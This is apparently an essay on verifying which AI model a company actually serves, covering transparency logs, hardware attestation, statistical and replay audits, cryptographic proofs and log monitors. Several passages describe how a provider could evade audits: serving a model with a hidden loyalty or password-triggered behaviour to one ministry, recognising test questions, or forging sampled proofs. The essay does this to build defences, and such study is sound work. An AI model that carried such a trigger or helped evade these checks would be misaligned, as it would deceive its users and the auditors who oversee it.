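Dittmar and colleagues tested the model between December 2025 and early March 2026. To check whether Apple had changed it during that time, they repeated some of their earlier requests, got the same results and concluded that it had not. With an attested weight hash in the public log, they could have checked this directly.

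### Routing and selective serving

Suppose Example AI logs two releases, A and B, but serves B to only one ministry. If devices accept any logged release, the attestations will be valid and people at the ministry will have no reason to think they are the only ones getting B.

Apple's system makes this kind of targeting difficult by hiding the user's identity until a server has been chosen. The device first identifies itself to a separate service, which gives it a long-lived token with a blind signature. The service signs the token without seeing its finished form, so nobody can later match the token to the person who received it. The device then exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens, which show only that it may use Apple's system.

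To send a request, the device asks for a set of available servers. The load balancer, which distributes work among the servers, picks them without any information about the user. The device verifies their attestations, encrypts the request to them and sends it through a relay that another company runs. The relay receives the device's internet address but cannot read the request, while Apple's gateway receives the one-time token without the address. Only the server can decrypt the request, and it is supposed to delete the request after answering.

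If a company used the same routing for a chatbot and put release B on 1% of its servers, an official who asked ten questions would probably never reach it, while an auditor who sent 300 test questions almost certainly would. Assuming that each question goes to a random server, the chances of reaching B at least once are:

```
official:  1 - 0.99^10   = about 10%
auditor:   1 - 0.99^300  = about 95%
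```

The auditor can identify the release she reached from the attestation, even if she notices nothing odd about the answers. To serve B to the official reliably, the company would have to put it on most of its servers, where everybody else would get it too.

This protection depends on the relay not sharing addresses with the company. Apple uses Cloudflare and Fastly as relays, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post from late 2025. A dishonest gateway could also give one person a unique encryption key and use it to recognise that person's requests. Apple guards against this by publishing the keys in its log.

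Dittmar and colleagues found that the server processing a request receives enough information to link the one-time token to the long-lived one, and so to tell which requests came from the same device. They were also able to use some "one-time" tokens between two and five times. The link between tokens becomes visible only after the request has reached a server, so it should not help anyone choose which server a particular person gets, but it does weaken the claim that nobody can connect one request with another.

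This routing would be hard to adopt for most chatbots. Their users log in, and many pay, so the company would have to separate accounts from questions, as Apple does. A ministry that rents dedicated servers loses the protection entirely, because the company knows whose servers they are.

The text of a question can also identify the person who asks it. A model with a hidden loyalty could behave normally until a question mentioned a particular ministry, and random routing would not prevent that. But the auditor would then have the same weights as everyone else, so she would at least be examining the right model.

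### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where some of the most demanding tasks now run on NVIDIA GPUs. Apple had used technology from Google's Gemini models to build its latest models. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple still controls the software and that its devices trust only software Apple has approved.

These servers use Intel processors to provide the trusted execution environments, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs to extend the protection to the model's computations, and Google's Titan chip to help verify that the machine starts correctly (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Apple and Google developed open-source software for the machines that host the protected environments. Apple says it includes that software in its transparency promises instead of relying on the hardware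 to block every attack from outside the environment.

Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware that belongs to the service. The ledger's stated purpose is to reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with or replaces a machine before it is put into use. It could also help against an attacker who extracts a signing key from a similar chip elsewhere and uses it to sign false reports, if users' devices reject hardware that is not in the ledger.

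For components that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust (the hardware or keys on which all later checks depend) from independent vendors. If the device requires both, an attacker who can forge one vendor's evidence still has to defeat the other's. Husain and Nguyen note that this also adds vendors, firmware and supply chains that users have to trust. Both points seem right to me in principle, since a second signature makes a false report harder to produce, but each extra component may have its own flaws.

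The second root matters most as a safeguard against Apple's own leaders. On the original servers, Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys, signs the software and writes the code that runs the checks on the user's device. Its leaders could in theory certify a key that isn't held in a protected chip, although an outside observer monitors how Apple prepares the servers. On Google Cloud, faking a report would also require evidence from hardware that Apple does not make.

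Apple did not switch on all of these protections at once. It said in June that the service would move gradually towards the full set during a summer preview.

### Google's Private AI Compute, Confer and the main chatbots

Google announced its own service, Private AI Compute, which runs on the company's TPU AI chips, in November 2025. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* credits Google with trying to limit how much of the system users have to trust without checking. At the time, however, Google had published no source code and had released only a summary of an outside review by the security firm NCC Group, so outsiders had much less to inspect than Apple had given them.

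Confer, a private chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, runs its models in trusted execution environments. The user's software checks an attestation before it sends a question.

The most widely used chatbots did not offer this in September 2026, when *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the field. It reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had not documented any such protection for their models' answers, and that Google's and Amazon's cloud interfaces for AI models did not expose it either. A customer of these services therefore could not carry out the six steps above. *Beyond Training* estimates that companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it, because the underlying hardware is already in commercial use.

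OpenAI and Anthropic are both working on this, according to Shiina and colleagues. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* discusses how to protect the developer's model as well as the user's data. Protecting the model gives developers a reason of their own to adopt the hardware, since a server can keep the weights encrypted until they are inside the trusted execution environment, where they are harder to steal. But a company could use the hardware only to protect its weights and never let customers see an attestation.

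### What users still have to trust

Attestation reduces how much users have to trust the AI company, but it requires them to trust the chip makers. Anyone who controls a maker's certification keys can vouch for a machine that does not exist. The designs are also hard for outsiders to examine. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes a long effort to reverse-engineer NVIDIA's protections, which had little public documentation. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in older trusted execution environments, and there is no strong reason to think the newer ones are free of them.

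Chips also run firmware, low-level software that the maker can update. A flaw in it may undermine every attestation until the owner installs a fix, so the user's app must have a current list of safe versions and reject all others. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) lists AMD firmware and Intel software modules among the components with public source code, so outsiders can inspect some of this code.

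Physical access is a more serious problem, because the company under suspicion may own the data centre. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that in 2025 researchers broke protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA with less than $1,000 of equipment. Its author knew of no general-purpose trusted execution environment that could withstand a physical attack with a budget of $10,000. The makers' security documents exclude at least some of these attacks: AMD's excludes certain attacks on a running machine's memory, and NVIDIA's excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". Those exclusions may be reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's guards, but they are a problem for an auditor who suspects the company that employs the guards.

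To make tampering visible, Apple takes detailed images of the components during manufacturing, activates a tamper switch when it seals each server and checks the hardware again on arrival. After servers enter service, it takes new images of a sample of them. Apple (2026) reports that the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's statement about its controls over the provisioning system for the year to 30 April 2026.

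An AI developer could also rent servers from a company it has no close ties to. The developer's leaders would then need that company's help to tamper with the hardware. A conspiracy would still be possible, but harder to arrange and keep secret. The hardware protects considerably better against a rogue engineer with only remote access, who would need to find a software flaw or get into the data centre.

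Finally, the checks are only as trustworthy as the app that performs them. If Example AI writes the app, it can send one customer an update that skips the attestation and still displays a green tick. A website is worse because the company sends the checking code again on each visit. An app from an independent developer would avoid the conflict of interest. Failing that, the company could put every version of its own app in a binary transparency log, and the phone's operating system could refuse to install any version that isn't in the log.

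## Checking the served model from its answers

Suppose Example AI's servers are ordinary machines that produce no attestation. Outsiders then have a log entry with a weight hash and a stream of answers, and they need some other way to connect the two. There are three main methods:

| Method | What happens | Who needs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | An auditor tests whether a batch of answers looks like the logged model's work | The auditor, for the better tests |
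| Replay | An auditor reruns sampled requests on the logged weights and compares the results | The auditor, or a protected machine that she trusts |
| Cryptographic proof | The company proves that weights matching a published commitment produce a particular answer | Only the company |

Anyone can audit a model with open weights. For a closed model, the first two methods mostly depend on the company giving an auditor a copy.

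### Statistical tests and quantised copies

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well an outsider could detect a substituted model through an ordinary interface. It considers providers who serve a quantised copy, send only some requests to a cheaper model, or recognise test questions and send those to the genuine model. A provider can also withhold data that would help with detection, such as the probability the model gave each token (a word or part of a word).

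Most of the tests did badly against quantised copies. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models, but the classifiers told the original from the copy only 49% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. Similar classifiers had earlier distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy. Exam scores were little help either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. When asked to identify themselves, the models gave a family name at best, and a system prompt could make them give a false one.

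Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, measures how different two sets of answers are, in this case by counting how often they have the same token in the same position. It had some success when a quantised copy of a large model answered every request. When the copy answered only 20% of them, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest one. One advantage for closed models is that the test needs only reference answers. An auditor could save some during an audit and ask the same questions later, though the company might recognise them.

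Token probabilities gave a much stronger signal, but the provider has to disclose them, and the auditor needs the reference weights to know what they should be.

### API-TAIL

Honest providers also serve the same model in different ways. They choose their own temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens), discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own system prompts. A test that compares answers with one standard set may therefore flag an honest provider by mistake.

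Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published in October, deal with this by looking for individual answers that don't fit the rest of the batch. The auditor runs the claimed model on her own machine and calculates how surprising it finds each answer:

```
surprise of a token = -log(probability the claimed model gives it)

z = (total surprise - expected surprise) / standard deviation
```

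She then chooses the temperature that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero. This corrects for changes that affect the whole batch, such as a provider's unusual temperature. Next, she counts the answers with a z score above 3 and flags the provider if the count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, she simulates honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the 95th percentile of the count for each, and takes the highest. For short answers from one of the models, she would flag a provider if more than seven of 200 answers scored above 3.

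Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses. They measured false alarms on 26 honest endpoints, the addresses through which providers offer a model, and simulated cheating by mixing in real answers from six other models. These are the results for 200 requests when the main substitute answered 10% of them:

| Claimed model and answer length | Detection rate | False alarms at the worst honest endpoint |
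|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 30 tokens | 33% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 400 tokens | 69% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, up to 30 tokens | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, up to 400 tokens | 100% | 6.9% |

Across all the substitutes, the detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Under the same conditions, two older tests, including a version of maximum mean discrepancy, detected nothing on the short answers. An audit cost less than 16 cents in charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU, so a newspaper or consumer group could afford to run one every day on a model with open weights.

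API-TAIL was worst at detecting Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. When the developer's own platform served Qwen3.6-27B with the usual settings, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it wrote a quarter of 400 long answers. This substitution is close to a rollback, which is one of the substitutions that a log of releases is supposed to expose. The test was much better at detecting models from other families, but a company trying to deceive its auditor would more likely serve a relative of the claimed model.

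API-TAIL also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. API-TAIL can therefore detect some changes outside the weights, but the auditor would have to find out which part had changed.

### Replay and rounding errors

Replay seems simpler. The auditor confirms that her copy of the weights has the logged hash, runs the same request and compares the answers. She also needs the system prompt, the settings and the random seed the server used to pick tokens. If everything else is the same, a different answer should mean that the company used a different model.

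In practice, honest runs differ too. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Here is the same sum in two orders, rounding every result to three digits:

```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  =  100 + 0.4  =  100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  =  100 + 0.8  =  101
```

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the order in which a GPU does its arithmetic often depends on how many requests the server is processing together. A different order can change the results very slightly. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small change can affect which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services with randomness turned off, and no answer exactly matched the one from their own copy of the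 model.

One remedy is deterministic inference, in which the same request always produces the same bits. *Vosti* (2026) uses a strict definition, under which every run with the same model, configuration, prompt and sampling state must give identical logits, the scores from which a model picks each token. Two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have modes meant to achieve this, but both produced mismatches when the tests varied conditions such as batch size. Vosti's own software restricts the choice of GPU routines to avoid such mismatches. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text at normal speed, recomputes it in a fixed order and rolls back any token that differs before the user receives it.

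Exact replay makes disputes easy to settle, but the outputs must match bit for bit. *EigenAI* (2026), a design that relies on independent reruns, notes that a single bit of drift would make an honest disagreement look like cheating. The auditor therefore needs the same type of chip and the same software as the company. The company would have to keep old versions available for as long as anyone might question an answer.

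*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) allows for some numerical noise instead. The server saves a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's intermediate values for every 32 tokens, and the auditor checks whether her own run gives similar values. In the paper's tests, this caught every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm, and it worked across different GPUs. The check is also faster than the original run, because the auditor already has the answer and can process it all at once.

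Intermediate values are useful even when the text matches. Two checkpoints may both answer "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, so a match on such a short answer provides very little evidence about the weights.

### IMMACULATE and random audits

An auditor can get much of the benefit of replay without seeing the weights. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose the following procedure:

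1. The company publishes a hash of the full-precision weights. This could be the hash in the log entry.
2. While answering each request, the server records the logits behind its choices and sends the user a hash of them with the answer.
3. The auditor asks questions as if she were an ordinary customer. Once she has an answer, she reveals who she is and demands a proof.
4. The company reruns the request with the full-precision weights. It forces the rerun to pick the same tokens, so that one early difference does not change everything after it.
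5. A protected or cryptographic computation checks both hashes and reports how far the recorded logits are from the recomputed ones. The weights stay secret.
6. The auditor flags the answer if too many of its tokens have a large gap.

The server has to commit to its logits in the second step, before it can distinguish an audit from an ordinary request. Otherwise, it could answer ordinary requests with a model that takes less compute and run the right one only for audits.

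Recording the logits reduced the servers' throughput by 0.3% to 1%. The proof in the fifth step was 400 to 900 times slower than normal inference. Guo and colleagues ran it in a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor, so the auditor in their prototype still has to trust some hardware. But the GPUs that serve customers need no special protection, and only a tiny share of requests needs a proof.

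The gap was large for about 0.017% of tokens with an honest copy of Llama 3 70B, 1.7% with an 8-bit copy, and 11% with the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Guo and colleagues set thresholds at which they expected to flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000. With those thresholds, they caught between 42% and 99% of answers from smaller models but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those from quantised copies.

Even a weak check can work if the auditor repeats it often enough. Suppose the company cheats on 10% of requests and each audit of a dishonest answer has a 1% chance of catching it. After 3,000 audits, the chance of at least one detection is

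```
1 - (1 - 0.10 × 0.01)^3000 = about 95%
```

This calculation assumes that the company cheats to save money or to overcharge. Guo and colleagues consider only providers who cheat on at least 10% of requests and cannot tell the auditor from other customers. They explicitly exclude a provider who would accept higher costs to serve a different model. These limits are reasonable for consumer fraud, because substituting a cheaper model on one request in a million saves almost nothing. But a chief executive who wants to serve a disloyal model to one ministry does not need to cheat often, and would gladly pay to run two models.

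### The cost of cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets anyone check an answer without having the weights or trusting a chip maker. The company publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights as a hash does but also allows proofs about them. It then expresses the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and proves that the committed weights, the prompt and the answer satisfy them. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights. The log entry should include the commitment next to the ordinary hash, and the auditor should also compute the commitment from her own copy of the files.

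Proofs take a lot of computation because they must account for every intermediate value, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips were not built for (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). Proving times have fallen quickly, though. In 2024, zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a pass of 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a new system from Anthropic that works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters.

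| System | Model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | 111 |

These speeds come from different hardware and different tasks. For example, a FlashProve proof by default checks only the one token after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens, whereas Sable checks a whole reply.

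At public GPU prices, a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. A company with a million such requests a day would pay $64,000 a day to prove them all, or $64 to prove a random thousand. Each proof is about 135 megabytes, and a single processor core can check it in 19 seconds. Sable is meant for open models because its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights and are about 19 megabytes each.

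Both systems avoid the rounding problem by replacing the model with a version that calculates only in whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. Such a version is in effect another quantised copy, so the company would have to serve it to users and the auditor would have to test it.

### Proofs of a random part of the calculation

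The company can save a lot of time by proving only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the server commits to all the model's intermediate values in a Merkle tree. The verifier then picks one of the final values at random. The server reveals that value, the values that fed into it and the weights that connect them, and the verifier checks the arithmetic. She then picks one of those input values at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until she reaches the original question.

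For Llama 2 7B, the server took 5.8 milliseconds to make the commitment, while zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a full proof on the same machine. The sampled proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM's, and it revealed some of the weights. It distinguished the chat version of the model from the base version in every test, as long as the server had committed to the values of the model it actually ran.

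A server that forges the values may be harder to catch. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of constructing false values, and none worked. But they note that if a forger changes one value in a layer of 4,096, a single random path has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through it. They leave full protection against such forgeries in language models as an open problem.

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divide the calculation into chunks and fully prove a few of them. For Llama 2 70B, they proved five of 163 chunks (the first, the last and three random ones), which took 1,259 seconds. If exactly one of the other 161 chunks is false, the audit has a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of catching it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault.

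The server must also commit to every chunk before anyone chooses the sample. If the server's own commitment determines the sample, a dishonest server can make up false values, see which chunks would be checked and start again until the sample misses the false ones. For the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore want an outside service to record exactly one commitment per request before the random choice. A transparency log with witnesses could do this, as long as it rejected any second commitment for the same request.

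*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes another option for users of open models. Two servers split the work, and the user's device checks the result with data that the developer publishes alongside the weights. For Llama 2 70B, the device has to store 179 megabytes instead of 140 gigabytes. The user has to trust that the two servers are not working together.

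### How many requests to check

Suppose Example AI answers 0.1% of requests with the wrong model, choosing them at random, and that every check is decisive. One check misses the substitution 99.9% of the time, so the chances of catching at least one case are:

```
1,000 checks:  1 - 0.999^1000  = about 63%
3,000 checks:  1 - 0.999^3000  = about 95%
```

The total number of requests hardly matters, so 3,000 checks work about as well for a billion requests as for a million. But the number of checks needed depends heavily on how often each check catches a substituted answer. If a check catches only 1.3% of them, as in IMMACULATE's weakest result, 1,000 checks have about a 1.3% chance of detecting any substitution, and a 95% chance requires roughly 230,000 checks.

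If the same 0.1% of requests all come from one ministry and the auditor samples only from her own accounts, the probability of detection is zero, however many checks she makes. The calculation holds only if every request has a chance of being selected, and her sample cannot include the ministry's requests.

Routing that hides users' identities would help, and so would letting customers choose which of their own answers to check. If every answer the ministry receives comes from the wrong model, one decisive check is enough, as long as the company doesn't know in advance which answer the ministry will pick. For a replay, the ministry would have to show its question to an auditor who has the weights, which it may not want to do. A proof from the company avoids this, since the company has already seen the question.

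### Models that differ only on rare inputs

The sample log entry for Example Chat included the claim that everyone gets a particular system "and no other". Statistical tests can support the first part of that claim reasonably well by showing that most answers look like the logged model's. They can provide very little evidence that no other model is being served, especially if the other model is almost the same as the logged one.

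A checkpoint B might behave exactly like the audited checkpoint A except on one question in a million, such as questions about a certain ministry's contracts. Even if B answers every user, an auditor who asks 200 ordinary questions has a 0.02% chance of hitting a difference. She would need about three million questions for a 95% chance. A better statistical test would not help if she has only collected answers that A would also have given. If a secret password triggers the difference, she may never find it.

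Spot checks by replay or proof have a similar weakness. When A and B give the same answer, the company can run B for the user and afterwards prove that A produces that answer. The proof is valid and the user has lost nothing, but it doesn't show what will happen on the next question. Comparing intermediate values might reveal that B was running, if the differences were larger than the usual numerical noise. A careful company could avoid even this by running A on ordinary questions and B only on rare ones.

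However, replay and proofs, unlike statistical tests, let people check the particular answer they care about. If B gives the ministry a harmful answer that A would not have given, the company cannot prove that the logged weights produced it. A ministry could therefore demand a proof for every answer before acting on it. At Sable's price, 10,000 long requests a day would cost $640, which a defence ministry could afford but the provider of a free chatbot could not.

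The proof must also cover the random choice of tokens. Otherwise the company could generate many answers with A and send the one it liked best. Sable prevents this by deriving the random seed from a number the user supplies, but FlashProve does not check sampling.

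## Who would read the log and refuse unlogged models

Example AI could log every release and let customers check every answer, and the ministry could still end up with an unreviewed model. A log protects people only if somebody does each of three jobs. Witnesses check that the log has only grown. Monitors read the entries and look for false or unauthorised ones. Clients, meaning the software or customers that use the model, refuse any model that isn't in the log. If one job is left undone, the company has a simple way around the other two:

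| Missing job | What Example AI could do |
|---|---|
| Witnesses | Show the auditor an entry for checkpoint A and the ministry an entry for checkpoint B |
| Monitors | Log the unreviewed checkpoint B openly, because nobody reads the entry |
| Clients that refuse | Serve checkpoint B without logging it |

Finding enough witnesses is mostly a matter of organisation. But monitors have to understand the entries, and clients have to be willing to go without an unlogged model they wanted to use.

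### Who can recognise a bad entry

Google can recognise a false certificate for google.com, and anyone can spot two hashes for one version of a Go module. Transparency.dev gives an even better example, the firmware log for the USB Armory, a tiny computer. Each entry identifies the source code, the tools that compile it and the hash of the compiled program, so anyone can compile the code and compare hashes.

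She could not do this with a large AI model, because she would need the training data, the training code and enough chips for a second training run. Banerjee and Aarne also note that training is not deterministic, so even a second run with the same data and code would probably produce a different hash.

A stranger who reads the model log can still catch some problems, such as two entries for the same version, an entry with no audit, or an audit report that lists a different hash from the entry that cites it. But if an entry is complete and its hash is new, she can't tell whether an auditor spent weeks testing that checkpoint or nobody outside the company has ever seen it. Only someone who has the weights, or has reviewed them, can tell. For a closed model, few people have done either, and the company employs most of those people or has them under contract.

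### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Even people who could easily recognise a bad entry do not always check the log. Cloudflare runs a public service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that turns names such as example.com into numeric addresses. Devices must reach it before they can look up any names, so its certificate covers the number itself. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that a certificate authority called Fina CA issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025.

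Fina submitted the certificates to public logs. Cloudflare runs logs of this kind and a monitor that warns its customers about certificates they did not request. It was also best placed to know that it had not requested these twelve. But it did not start investigating until 3 September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first one.

Outsiders had to point the problem out several times. Someone posted about a suspicious certificate on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Cloudflare then received two reports through its programme for reporting security flaws, and its staff misjudged both. A message to a public mailing list finally reached the right team, which replied 34 minutes later. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, was blocking the certificates by that evening, and Fina revoked the last three valid ones the next morning. It had already revoked the other nine, some within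 minutes of issuing them.

Cloudflare admits to three failures. Its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates that cover IP addresses. Even if it had, Cloudflare had no good way to filter the alerts, because it manages too many legitimate certificates for people to review them all. And it had not switched the alerts on for all of its domains, because they were so noisy.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said it had made them for internal tests and destroyed the secret keys, which Cloudflare cannot verify. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's devices did not trust Fina by default. Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one". Most software that looks up internet names does not require certificates to be in a log, so the certificates would have worked just as well there if Fina had not logged them.

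A log of AI models could produce the same noise if it had an entry for every small product test.

### How reliable the monitors are

Most domain owners leave the reading to a monitoring service. *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021) examined five of these services in October 2018, using about three million certificates for 6,000 websites. None of the five guaranteed a complete list of a site's certificates. For some sites, even the combined results of all five were probably incomplete. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that 12.6% to 52.3% of the relevant certificates were missing from the results in such tests.

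Sun and colleagues tested six monitors for 52 days in early 2020 and found 14 potential flaws. One service treated capital and small letters as different, so a search for www.facebook.com would not have found a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm". Browsers ignore the capitals, so the certificate would have worked. They propose adding "watchers", who send the same searches to several monitors and compare the results.

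These numbers are old, and some of the flaws are gone. *Analyzing Compliance and Complications of Integrating Internationalized X.509 Certificates* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer test of five services, all of which treated capital and lowercase letters alike. But one ignored a certificate's "common name" field if it contained a space. Chrome and Safari do not rely on that field to identify a website, so this flaw matters less than it might seem. A company could try something similar in a model log by entering a second system under "Example-Chat" instead of "Example Chat". Monitors should therefore read everything that a company's release keys have signed, not just search for product names.

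A monitor could read every entry in a model log. If 100 AI companies each added eight entries a day, it would have to read only 800. By comparison, Li and colleagues calculated that in 2018 a domain owner who wanted to avoid relying on a monitoring service had to process about 5 million certificate records a day, or 28 gigabytes.

Sigstore's log already contains signatures for some AI models, but in 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits was still preparing the log's monitoring program, rekor-monitor, for production use. The program checks that nobody has altered old entries and alerts developers when a new entry uses their identity. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* describes additions including support for the new version of the log, better filtering by certificate, and a ready-made workflow that anyone with a GitHub repository can run. Developers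 still had to set up the monitor themselves, and a hosted service that would send alerts to anyone who filled in a web form was only a possible next step.

For an AI company, rekor-monitor would be a cheap alarm against a thief or a rogue engineer, but it would not help outsiders much.

### Candidates for the job

At least six kinds of organisation could monitor a model log, and each has something the others lack:

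| Monitor | Access | Incentive | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's security team | Everything | Strong against insiders, weak against its own leaders | None | Low |
| Contracted auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Fees and reputation | Partial, since the company often pays | High |
| Government AI institutes | Sometimes deeper than other outsiders get | Public safety and national interest | Good, except from their own government | High |
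| Large customers | Their own questions and answers | Strong | Good | Moderate |
| Rival firms | The public log and ordinary accounts | Strong but self-interested | Partial | Low |
| Civil society | The public log and ordinary accounts | Public interest | Good | Low for reading entries, high for testing models |

The developer's own security team will probably be the first to check the log properly and refuse unlogged models. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' account of the meeting, proving which version of a model is running looks technically feasible and commercially useful, partly as a protection against insiders. But this protection is weaker when the chief executive is responsible for the unlogged model, because the security team would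 have to report it to the chief executive.

Auditors have more freedom to speak, but they often can't examine what they would need to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, reports that in December 2025 most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They depended on the companies' goodwill for that access and sometimes for funding, and companies often updated their systems without inviting them back. With a log, auditors would at least know that there was something new to test, but they would still need the company's permission to test it properly.

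Government institutes have had deeper access in some cases, including to internal documents. But they may have to obey their own governments, which is a weakness in a monitor as well as in a witness.

The ministry in our example is the best placed to catch selective serving, because it is the only outsider that sees the answers it receives. Doing so would take replays or proofs, and several large customers could share the cost.

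Rivals have the skills to read the log. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's systems. But rivals could also gain from a false alarm about a competitor, so nobody should take a rival's accusation seriously unless it comes with log entries or signed evidence that other people can check.

Civil society groups have little access but can read the log without asking anyone. The log would improve on most of what companies publish. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them from the published information. A university or newspaper could use a short program to check every entry for duplicate versions and missing audits, much as Source Spotter does for Go.

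Somebody also needs to check the monitors. According to Altiorem's summary, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors" similar to the PCAOB, the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Such a body could plant a harmless duplicate in a test copy of the log and see which monitors report it.

### An auditor who publishes the hash she tested

The few people who can recognise a reviewed checkpoint could share that ability with everyone else. Suppose an auditor tests Example Chat, computes the hash of the weights herself, and puts it in the log under her own key:

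```
auditor:          Northgate Testing, key 2
tested:           2026-11-02 to 2026-12-11
weights:          3fa9...
system prompt:    c27e...
filters:          81d0...
inference code:   5b46...
report:           e90c...
```

In January the company logs version 4.1.3 with the same four hashes. A journalist who knows nothing about the weights can see that the hashes match. In March the company logs version 4.1.4, which has the weight hash 8d20... but still cites report e90c. She searches the auditors' entries for 8d20 and finds nothing. She knows that no auditor has publicly reported testing these weights, and that the report the company cites is about different ones.

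She can't conclude that anything is wrong with the model, because the company may have rounded the weights to run on cheaper chips, or an auditor may have tested them and published nothing. But she and every customer have a precise question to ask.

The auditor should add her entry to the log before the release, using a key that the company does not control. Otherwise the company could pressure her to change the hash afterwards. She must also be able to compute the hash and have a contract that lets her publish it.

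An auditor may not need a copy of the weights. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes another design, a "clean room" that runs the audit inside a trusted execution environment. The weights never leave the environment, but the auditor can confirm which weights she tested, and she can keep her tests secret from the company. McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote the paper for Tinfoil, which sells the service.

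Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tried the approach on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It ran tools that record the model's internal activity as well as its answers. The protection made these tests about a third slower, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use. Most of the delay arose because the tools made the main processor send instructions to the GPUs one at a time, and the hardware has to encrypt each exchange. An auditor could easily accept this delay. But *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current protected hardware is usually impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

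### Who could refuse an unlogged model

Browser makers can enforce certificate logging because a handful of them supply nearly everyone's browser. AI has no equally good candidate for this role.

The closest equivalent is the software that people use to reach a model. A phone's operating system, an office program or a coding tool could refuse to send a question unless the server proved that it was running a logged system. An online proposal, *Safety cases we can check together*, suggests including an identity hash in each deployed model's ID. Software could then look up the hash automatically, although it would still need proof that the server was running the model identified by that hash. But AI companies write the most popular chat apps and have no reason to make those apps refuse the companies' own unlogged models. An independent program that refuses unlogged models may lose its users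 to one that accepts them.

Cloud platforms could do more, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models and could require a log entry before they list one. If the platform also runs the model, it could hash the files as it loads them and compare the result with the log. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each would be policing a company it has a stake in. The rule also would not cover models that developers serve from their own machines.

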